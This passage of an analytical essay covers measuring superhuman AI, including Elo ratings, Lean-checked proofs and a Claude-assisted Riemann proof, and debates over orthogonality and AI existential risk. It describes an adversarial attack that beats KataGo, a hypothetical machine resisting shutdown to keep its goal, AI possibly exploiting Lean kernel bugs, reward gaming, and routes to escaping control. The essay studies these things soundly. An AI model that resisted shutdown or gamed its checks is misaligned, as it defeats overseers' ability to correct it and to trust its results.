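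They propose keeping the task the same for everyone and changing the interface, meaning the way the test-taker receives the problem and gives an answer. Testers could present a maze to one animal through smells and to another through sounds. A fair interface neither gives away part of the solution nor hides anything the test-taker needs. This is hard to guarantee, because two versions can contain the same information and still differ in difficulty. For example, most chess players would find a position harder to judge from a list of 64 letters than from a board.

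The test should also start with very simple problems, then adjust their complexity and the speed of the exchange to the test-taker. If a tester doesn't know which interface suits a subject, it is fairest to try many and keep the best result. A low score is therefore always provisional. People assumed that Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until someone realised she could spell out words by blinking.

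A test can have an interface suited to the test-taker and still measure the wrong thing. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think this happened with Lambda One, the test on which a simple program matched people.

In their later paper, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a way to score such tests without comparing test-takers with one another. They plot the share of problems an agent solves at each level of difficulty. The area under this curve is the agent's capability. Its generality measures how consistently it solves easy problems before failing at hard ones:

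generality = 1 / √(2M − capability²)

where M is the area under the curve after multiplying each point by its difficulty.

Suppose one agent solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, so a problem's difficulty fully predicts whether the agent will solve it. Its capability is 5, M is 12.5, and the expression under the root is 25 − 25 = 0, so its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half the problems at every level up to 10, so difficulty alone doesn't predict which of those it will solve. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so its generality is 1 / √(50 − 25) = 0.2.

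The researchers applied this to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to continue series of letters. Two of the programs, built around arithmetic patterns, solved some hard series but missed easy ones that followed a different kind of rule. These two programs were very capable but less general than most of the people. In another comparison, humans, macaques and six neural networks had to recognise distorted pictures. Humans had the highest capability and generality. On the easiest pictures, humans and macaques always scored above 60% (guessing would get 50%), but none of the networks did so consistently.

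Neither number depends on how anyone else did, provided that difficulty is measured from the problem itself. In principle, both could describe a machine far above the human level. Their weakness is that they depend on how difficulty is defined. When the researchers compared 419 programs for sorting iris flowers into species, a neural network was the most capable under one definition of difficulty, and a much simpler statistical method was the most capable under another.

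Ranking test-takers gets harder as they become less alike, because a task that is hard for one may be trivial for another. Researchers can still rank them using a scale of task difficulty, but they have to justify that scale.

### Desert ants and octopuses

Pluralists argue that we shouldn't expect a common scale at all. Oldenburg and colleagues support this view with the example of desert ants, which live where there are few landmarks. An ant keeps track of how far it has walked and in which directions, then works out a straight path home. If it goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. This method works well in the desert but would work poorly in a forest, where obstacles block the direct path and an animal does better to remember landmarks. Pluralists infer that there is no single best way to navigate, because different methods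 suit different animals and places.

Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, which is finding a good route with uncertain information, and that only their methods differ. They can also accept that the best method depends on the available memory, energy and time. On this view, the ant's method is a good one for an animal with a tiny brain.

Pluralists answer that "route planning" is a description we impose from outside. Oldenburg and colleagues state this view as the claim that the ant is just following chemical gradients that happened to help its ancestors survive. That claim is odd, because Oldenburg and colleagues have just described the ant as measuring distance and direction. If someone moves a homing desert ant, it walks to where the nest would have been from its old position. A ship's navigator who didn't know about a current would make the same kind of error, which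 is good evidence that the two are solving a similar problem.

I think "similar" is as far as the realist reply gets, though. -->

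## Observations of AI systems that outperform people

Researchers can study machines that outperform every person at a task without settling what kind of intelligence the machines have, just as they can observe whether an ant gets home without settling what kind it used. Measuring the machines' ability is harder. Once a machine beats everyone, ranking it against people can't show how much it improves after that. Examiners who are worse at the task than the machine may also be unable to mark its answers.

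Researchers can evaluate AI systems that outperform people by playing the systems against each other, having a computer check their answers, or measuring what happens when people act on those answers.

### Ratings from games between machines

Chess players already use a scale that extends beyond the best humans. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, devised it, and the world chess federation adopted it in 1970. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The weaker player can expect to score

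expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

per game, where d is the gap between the two ratings. Players with equal ratings each expect half the points. If the gap is 800, then d/400 is 2 and 10² is 100, so the weaker side expects 1/101, or about 1% of the points. Over 100 games, that might mean two draws and 98 losses.

After each game, a player's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score)

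where K is 10 for top players. Someone who draws with an opponent rated 800 points higher gains 10 × (0.5 − 0.01), or about 5 points. The favourite would have gained only 0.1 points by winning. Ratings therefore tend to settle at the level where the predictions come true on average.

Games against people can't determine the Elo rating of a program that wins every time, because the formula predicts that the weaker side will score occasionally, however large the gap. But the program can be rated through a chain of matches, each against a slightly weaker program, down to one that people sometimes beat. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64%, so eight such steps cover a gap of 800 rating points, and every match is close enough to be informative. The best chess programs have ratings of around 3,600, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882. These ratings are only roughly comparable,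 since the programs mostly played other programs.

An Elo rating, like an IQ score, measures performance relative to others, but a rating list can include machines, so its ratings can go above those of the best human players.

A chess rating covers only chess, and it doesn't measure how intelligent a player is. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every predicted result unchanged, so the scale has no true zero, just as IQ has none. The size of a gap also depends on the game. Suppose two players are 800 points apart at chess and switch to a version in which a coin toss decides half the games. The weaker player now expects about 25.5% of the points, which corresponds to a gap of only 186, although neither player has become better or worse at chess.

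Websites rank chatbots with formulas similar to those used to rate chess players. The rules of chess determine who won, but no rule determines which of two answers to a question is better, so the websites ask visitors which they prefer. The ranking therefore depends on human judgment again, and a visitor may prefer a pleasant answer to a better one that they can't follow.

### A Go program that loses to weak play

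The Elo formula assumes that one number captures a player's strength. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found an exception. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo had enough search time to play at a superhuman level. Yet the attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

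No set of Elo ratings can fit the results among KataGo, the attacker and the amateurs. The attacker scores 97% against KataGo, which would put it about 600 points above KataGo. The amateurs beat the attacker, so they should be rated higher still, but KataGo beats them almost every time.

People could exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur Go player, studied how the attacker won and then beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

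Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained KataGo on positions that exposed the weakness, alternated many rounds of attack and retraining, and built a Go program on a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the earlier attacks, but the researchers then trained new attackers that won 91% of their games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

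KataGo doesn't learn between games, so it can lose the same way repeatedly. A professional who lost to an amateur in some odd way would work out what had happened and avoid it in the next game. KataGo's repeated losses may therefore reflect this inability to learn between games rather than a failure to understand Go.

However, the comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the attacker found the weakness by playing an enormous number of games against an opponent that never changed. Nobody has been able to do that with a grandmaster, so human players may have similar undiscovered weaknesses. Optical illusions show that people also make certain mistakes consistently.

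Either way, the result shows that a high rating measures only how a program does against the opponents it has met. A new kind of opponent may do much better. This matters for definitions of superintelligence that require a machine to win reliably, such as the one from Genewein and colleagues.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and soon became much better than any person. If its skill depended on ideas people can't grasp, that would be some evidence that its ability differs in kind from theirs.

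Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept only ideas that another program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. For each idea, they chose positions in which it led to AlphaZero's preferred move.

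Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new positions than in the first ones.

The experiment had only four players. It also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also selected ideas that were teachable. The experiment suggests that people can learn part of a superhuman skill, but it does not show how large that part is. AlphaZero's advantage may also depend on abilities that can't be taught, such as examining thousands of positions a second.

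### Checking answers by machine

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 may take a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 is right takes only a few seconds. A simple program can therefore check the answers of a machine far more capable than the program or the people who wrote it.

This works best where a fixed rule decides whether an answer is correct. In mathematics, people can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that makes every step explicit. A small program called a kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to become very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). There is no comparable test of whether a novel is good or a peace treaty is fair.

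A machine check can also confirm the wrong thing. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recommends asking about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians care about, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Torres also describes a paper on OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI had published a written proof and a Lean proof, and the paper showed that the two don't correspond, so the Lean check didn't cover the written argument.

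The Lean kernel, which checks proofs, could have bugs. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past versions have accepted proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. He also notes that people have had to retract several AI results that came without a Lean certificate, but none that came with one.

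Even a perfect checker can show only whether an answer is correct, not how much ability it took to find. Mathematicians usually judge that by how long other people have tried and failed, which can be misleading. Number theorists had spent decades trying to prove that certain numbers, called Landau-Siegel zeros, do not exist when OpenAI released a proof in October 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians working with AI models then found simpler and simpler versions, and an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, got it down to three pages. People had spent those decades missing an argument that was well within their ability to follow.

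### Measuring effects in the world

When there is no opponent and no checker, researchers can test a machine's advice by trying it out. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 500 patients to a machine's treatment plans and 500 to those of its best doctors. If 40 patients die in the machine's group and 50 in the doctors' group, chance alone could easily explain the difference. The hospital would need more than 3,000 patients in each group to detect a real difference between death rates of 8% and 10% with reasonable confidence.

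The number of lives saved also depends on things other than the machine's ability. Some patients will survive whatever anyone does, and others are beyond help, so a machine far more capable than the first might save hardly any more people. If the doctors don't understand a plan, they may carry it out badly. Nobody would want to measure a machine's ability to design a lethal virus by the virus's effects.

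In mathematics, a machine check and a measure of effects can give very different results. The Navier-Stokes problem was one of the hardest in the subject. Before anyone had solved it, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, wrote on the social network Mastodon that a solution would not radically change how scientists model the weather or the climate, because engineers and forecasters already know from experience what their methods can do (Tao, 2026).

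### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the usual statement, that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line.

The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about counting primes. If each whole number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,627 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

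On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper giving the argument in ordinary mathematical language.

People around the world began running the code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens had run the code without errors, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had also accepted it. Two of these checkers have mathematical proofs showing that they can't accept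 a false proof, which addresses the worry about bugs.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files passed, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Nobody has read all of the code. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) estimates that reading it at 1,000 characters a minute for eight hours a day would take more than 13 working years, even without stopping to think about it.

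Alpöge wrote that a version of the proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that he apologised three days later and said it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

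A few days after the announcement, Buzzard told *The Register* that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Almost every mathematician had already believed the theorem, and computers had confirmed the first 12 trillion cases (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*), but even after the proof mathematicians did not know why it was true.

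Writing about Navier-Stokes in *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) hold that a genuine proof must be both logical and intelligible. A machine can check a logical proof without understanding anything, while an intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. This distinction caused little trouble in the past, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first grasping why the theorem was true. AI can now produce proofs that are logical but not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede think this is a serious failing and would not call such an answer a solution.

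De Toffoli and Duede apply the same argument to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They add that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check every step themselves. This part of the argument is weaker, because in principle someone could also check 17 million lines of code, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that in practice mathematicians already rely on one another's results.

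Cutts takes the opposing view, that nobody needs to read a Lean proof to know it is correct. Anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable way to check proofs has to accept this one. She contrasts her view with that of the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who had said a year earlier that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof.

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, makes a comparison that supports Cutts's side. About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Neither that definition nor the definition of a computer program requires understanding. Everyone agrees that a neural network that beats grandmasters is a working chess program, although nobody can say what insight it uses. But Nesterov also points out that mathematicians have never written their papers to Hilbert's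 standard, so his definition is a poor guide to what they have wanted from proofs.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "proof". Both sides accept that the hypothesis is true and that an explanation would be valuable. That leaves open what mathematicians should work on and get credit for. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. Sanderson wants universities to reward good explanations as they have rewarded proofs of open problems.

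In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued similarly for less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results, refereeing them and finding the right proof to replace the first one. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ordered by how well people had digested them, with the Riemann proof last. He had also warned in his Mastodon post that an AI solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances.

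People quickly began working to understand the proof. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines, with a compact edition of 76,000. At Cutts's reading speed, the longer edition would take about three months of full-time work to read instead of 13 years. Rubinstein directed AI models to write a 265-page guide, though it leaves 13 of the steps it needs unproved. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

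Aaronson expects that people will take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. AI may speed this up, as it did for Landau-Siegel zeros. Some of the argument may never become simple. Until people have worked through it, the proof's length is poor evidence that it is beyond human understanding, because Alpöge made no attempt to keep it short and said that most of it was probably unnecessary.

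### Whether Claude understands it

The dispute over the proof has mostly been about whether people understand it, which is a separate question from whether Claude does. In 1976, mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. They understood the strategy, and the computer just worked through nearly 2,000 cases. The reverse could be true of the Riemann proof, if Claude grasped the argument before any person did.

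De Toffoli and Duede's case therefore has little bearing on how intelligent Claude is. If they are right, Claude has failed to give mathematicians what they wanted, but a brilliant person who can't explain an idea to anyone fails in the same way. A short, elegant proof wouldn't establish that Claude is intelligent either, since people can understand an argument whose source understood nothing.

Claude can't have produced the proof using anything like Block's lookup table, because nobody had an answer to store, and Pagel points out that calculation alone can't solve such problems either. She describes AI systems proposing a strategy, breaking the problem into smaller claims, trying to prove each one and abandoning dead ends. This looks much like a general method for solving problems.

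It is harder to tell how much of the understanding was Claude's. Alpöge, an expert, guided it through months of repeated attempts, according to the *Quanta* report that Torres summarises. By contrast, OpenAI got most of its hundreds of October results from a single prompt each. Alpöge has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end, which suggests that it was doing more than carrying out his plan, but his account can't show exactly which ideas were Claude's.

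A system that understands a proof, in the sense that its grasp carries over to new cases, should be able to do more with the proof afterwards. There is some evidence of this. Rewriting the proof at a small fraction of its length probably took some sense of which parts mattered, although a program without that sense could have removed duplicated or unused code. McBurnett also reports that the company Axiom extended the method to families of related number systems within ten days, though the extension so far assumes that three published theorems are correct. This shows that the ideas carry over, but people directed the work, and Claude may not have been the one that saw how to extend the method.

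AI models' explanations are less useful as evidence. In the lecture McBurnett quotes, Tao called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because models tend to dwell on trivial steps and rush past the interesting ones. Even a good explanation would prove little, because models in earlier experiments often defined a concept correctly and then failed to apply it.

In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who argued that AI isn't truly creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Asking good questions is a different ability from answering them, and a machine could have one without the other. But hardly any mathematician has posed a question that good, so by the same standard, nearly all mathematicians would lack creativity too.

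A fairer test would alter the problem, as researchers have done with simpler problems. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that closely resembles the zeta function but has zeros off the critical line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when applied to their function. A system that understood the proof should be able to find that step and explain why it fails. Textbooks discuss this function, so a model might have learned the general answer in training. A good examiner would therefore also use less familiar functions, including some for which the argument still works.

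## Which notion of intelligence the argument for catastrophic risk needs

Mathematicians could confirm that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct without deciding whether Claude understood it. Many people who warn about superintelligence similarly say that the danger depends on what a machine can do. But their main argument uses the word "intelligence" twice, and two philosophers think the word means something different each time.

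### The argument in two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

An existential risk here is a risk of human extinction. Catastrophic risks also include enormous and lasting damage that leaves some people alive.

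They call the first premise the singularity claim, after the "singularity", a common name for the moment when machines overtake people. The second is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It concerns final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, rather than instrumental goals, which are means to something else. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that an agent could exist at almost any point on it. On this view, a machine could be extremely intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

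Such a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to stay in existence and to keep its goal unchanged. The paperclip machine would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim needs general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. AlphaZero plays chess far better than anyone, but it can't escape human control because it has no information about the world beyond the board.

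The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding effective means to a given goal, whatever it is. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a measure of this kind, since the rewards come from outside the agent and the agent does not evaluate whether they are worth having.

If the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, its conclusion doesn't follow. The same mistake occurs in "Feathers are light, and light things can't be dark, so feathers can't be dark."

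Müller and Cannon then try using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, and they sometimes change them. Someone raised by their parents to make paperclips could decide there were better things to do. A machine that far exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same, so on this reading the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful.

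Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes a chess computer that calculates it could win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could turn it off. To reach that conclusion, it has to reason about things other than chess. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

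They ask why a machine that can think this broadly would not also ask whether chess matters. Their example is a vastly improved Go program. According to the standard argument, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They see no principle that would allow the first thought and rule out the second.

Treating instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then apply only to the instrumental part, while the singularity claim requires general intelligence as a whole.

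Müller and Cannon allow that very capable instrumental AI might be a catastrophic risk if people design or use it badly. They later told critics that they were testing the best-known argument for existential risk and had not tried to prove that no such risk exists.

### Whether a machine would want to change its goal

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He finds it hard to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

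He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal but thinks it would rarely change that goal. Suppose the paperclip machine considers preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and a million by switching, it will keep its goal.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip machine and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. It also offers a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The paperclip machine agrees because that produces more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that such cases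 refute only a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment is unaffected.

Häggström also replies that a superintelligent Go program can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese without believing it. It can likewise consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "likely to lose games of Go", it will conclude that the killing isn't bad in itself. If "bad" means "reducing the world's pleasure", it may agree that the killing is bad and carry on anyway, because it doesn't care about pleasure.

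Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* makes the same distinction between knowing what is right and wanting to do it. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics without wanting to act on them.

Häggström accepts that he would be wrong if three disputed claims about morality were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. The paperclip machine would then abandon its goal of making paperclips. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal.

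Dung argues that even the third claim would be little comfort. Philosophers who hold that a sincere moral judgement always motivates usually accept that someone can talk expertly about morality and remain unmoved, but they deny that such a person is making sincere moral judgements. They could say the same about a machine that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone.

Objective morality might not protect people anyway. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this might turn all available matter, including our bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

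### Where the argument stands

Häggström's reply seems right about the two meanings. The argument needs only one notion, skill at finding means to an end, as long as the skill is broad enough to cover people, computers and weapons as well as chess. An agent can widen its search for means without losing interest in the end, just as a general who gives up a battle is still trying to win the war. So a principle does separate the Go program's two thoughts, because only the thought about being turned off helps it win.

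It is less clear that real machines would have fixed final goals. People seem to change theirs. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we want, and Dung suggests that our real final goals may be drives such as the ones for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But hunger strikers have starved to death for a cause, so people sometimes put other goals ahead of these drives.

If a machine has no fixed final goal, or has several that conflict, the paperclip calculation won't stop it from changing, but it could change for the worse. Müller and Cannon assume that the results of reflection wouldn't be random. They may be right, but results that follow a pattern could still be terrible for people. Even thoughtful people who reflect on ethics all their lives end up disagreeing.

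*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another argument against the orthogonality thesis. It argues that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is reasonable for animals, but engineers don't have to build machines the way evolution built animals. Even if the argument applied to machines, it would offer little reassurance, because learning that serves a machine's needs might not serve ours, just as a mosquito's learning doesn't serve the person it bites.

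In the orthogonality thesis, however, Bostrom claims only that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible. A superintelligence with terrible goals could be possible but very unlikely, for instance if developers are good at giving machines the goals they intend. Estimating the size of the risk requires evidence about how training shapes goals.

Dung notes that developers usually train AI systems partly by rewarding certain results, and that a system can become very good at earning almost any reward they choose. For example, programs that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever, which takes skill but serves no useful purpose. Dung says it remains an open question whether developers could choose rewards this freely when training the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

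The singularity claim is also stronger than it needs to be. Most people who worry about AI think a superintelligence could escape human control, not that it certainly would. In the same exchange with critics, Müller and Cannon accepted that the argument might not need certainty. A risk requires only a reasonable chance that a machine would escape and a reasonable chance that its goals would be harmful.

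### Skill at finding means

Bostrom defines intelligence for this purpose as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He keeps it separate from rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Even if this man is irrational, he can still be brilliant at planning his appointments around that preference, which is the kind of skill Bostrom means by intelligence.

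In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong says that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term than "intelligence", which has too many other associations. The change might help with Müller and Cannon's objection, since few people would expect a machine to become kind just by becoming more efficient.

Bostrom deliberately leaves consciousness and the worth of an agent's goals out of his definition. The definition also has no unit of measurement and doesn't specify how to combine the skills it lists, so it can't rank a machine that predicts events very well but plans badly against one that does the reverse.

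A machine would also need more than skill to escape control. A brilliant planner can't carry out its plans if it runs on a computer with no network connection, no robot and nobody to talk to. The singularity claim therefore depends on what access people give a machine and whether it can get more.

### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to put a number on how effectively an agent gets what it wants. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he lists all the possible outcomes in the agent's order of preference and asks how small a target the agent hit. The usual formula is

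optimisation power in bits = log₂(N / n)

where N is the number of possible outcomes and n is the number that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved.

Suppose a factory can arrange its work in 1,024 ways, and a program searches for the one with the highest output. If it finds the best arrangement, it has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it finds only the fourth best, the target is the four arrangements that are at least that good, and log₂(1,024 / 4) is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target.

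Unlike IQ, this unit has a zero, doesn't compare the agent with people, and works for any goal, but the result depends on how one counts the outcomes. *How to measure optimisation power* questions what "a million random tries" means, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the comparison depend on a default, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the default is the factory's old routine, and that routine already produced the best arrangement half the time, the program's success is worth only 1 bit.

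The measure also doesn't account for how difficult the task was. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of checkers. A program can now play it perfectly by a fixed procedure, so it is odd to credit the program with great power each time it wins. An agent with more money or faster computers can also score higher without being cleverer.

For judging risk, the worst problem is that bits don't measure how much an outcome matters. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so putting it in one particular order takes about 226 bits, but choosing nuclear war over peace takes only 1 bit if those are the two possible outcomes. The number of bits could be useful only if the outcomes were ones people cared about. It would also have to cover many different situations, because a single success is little evidence of what else the agent could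 do.

### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

One route to a machine beyond human control is the intelligence explosion that Good described, in which each machine designs a better one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates the argument for people who doubt that there is any such thing as general intelligence. It needs three assumptions:

- There is some ability, G, such that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it still.
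- People can build a system that has more of G than they do.
- Large enough increases in G bring increases in another ability, H, that people care about.

This G is not Spearman's g. Unless something intervenes, G will then increase explosively, and H will increase with it. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning.

Suppose each program writes a successor that is 10% better at programming. After 50 generations, programming ability has grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If the ability to design drugs rises by one step each time programming ability doubles, it has risen by almost seven steps. This calculation doesn't require a measure of how intelligent any of the programs is.

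The calculation depends heavily on the growth rate not falling. Chalmers recognises that a 10% improvement might lead to one of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, programming ability would level off about 21% above where it started. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't supported their assumptions about growth well enough.

The third assumption is also uncertain. Chalmers warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. He thinks an explosion in the ability to do science is more plausible than one in the ability to be happy. He also thinks G could lead to H indirectly, since a system that is bad at designing drugs might still write a program that is good at it.

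The strong general factor in AI benchmark scores is some evidence that machines' abilities rise together. But that factor may largely reflect model size, and the benchmarks don't test the ability to take over a country.

Chalmers's version has the advantage that researchers can investigate it one ability at a time, for example by measuring whether programs that are better at programming also produce better successors. His version leaves out goals entirely, so it can support the singularity claim but not the orthogonality thesis.

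### Danger without understanding

Searle thought that a computer could outperform everyone and still have no intelligence, because it would lack conscious comprehension. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence, for his argument, by behaviour alone. He argues that a system whose outputs look superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it is really intelligent. This seems clearly right, since a machine that empties someone's bank account leaves them no better off if it felt nothing.

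Understanding in the other sense, a grasp that carries over to new situations, matters more. The smallpox virus killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century without any understanding. But people eradicated it by vaccinating everyone around each infected person, and the virus couldn't understand this strategy and find a way around it.

A machine that tried to take power would face opponents who kept changing their methods. If it had only learned what to do in familiar situations, it might fail as the Go program KataGo did when an otherwise weak player used a strategy that was new to it. The argument that humans could lose control of AI therefore requires a machine with a practical grasp of people and computers that carries over to new situations. A machine without that grasp could still cause a catastrophe, for example by giving a terrorist a working recipe for a virus.

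In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers says that the argument also works if intelligence is defined as understanding, because machines with greater understanding could build machines with even greater understanding.

### Whether a jagged machine could be dangerous

The usual definitions of superintelligence require superiority in virtually every domain, but Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity if it were superior in only some strategically important domains. A machine that could break into any computer, persuade almost anyone and design new weapons would be frightening even if it were bad at unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry.

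This weakens Müller and Cannon's objection further. They assume that a machine able to escape control would also be good at reflecting on its goals, because it would be good at everything. But a jagged machine could be excellent at strategy and poor at ethics. They could answer that both require an ability to step back from the task. That may be true of people, but machines' abilities don't have to come in the same combinations.

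A gap in a machine's abilities might also protect people. For example, a machine that couldn't tell when people were lying to it would be easier to trap. How dangerous a jagged machine is depends on which abilities a particular disaster requires and whether the machine can make up for those it lacks, perhaps by hiring people or using other programs, so the danger can't be judged from an average score across all domains.

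### Realists, pluralists and risk

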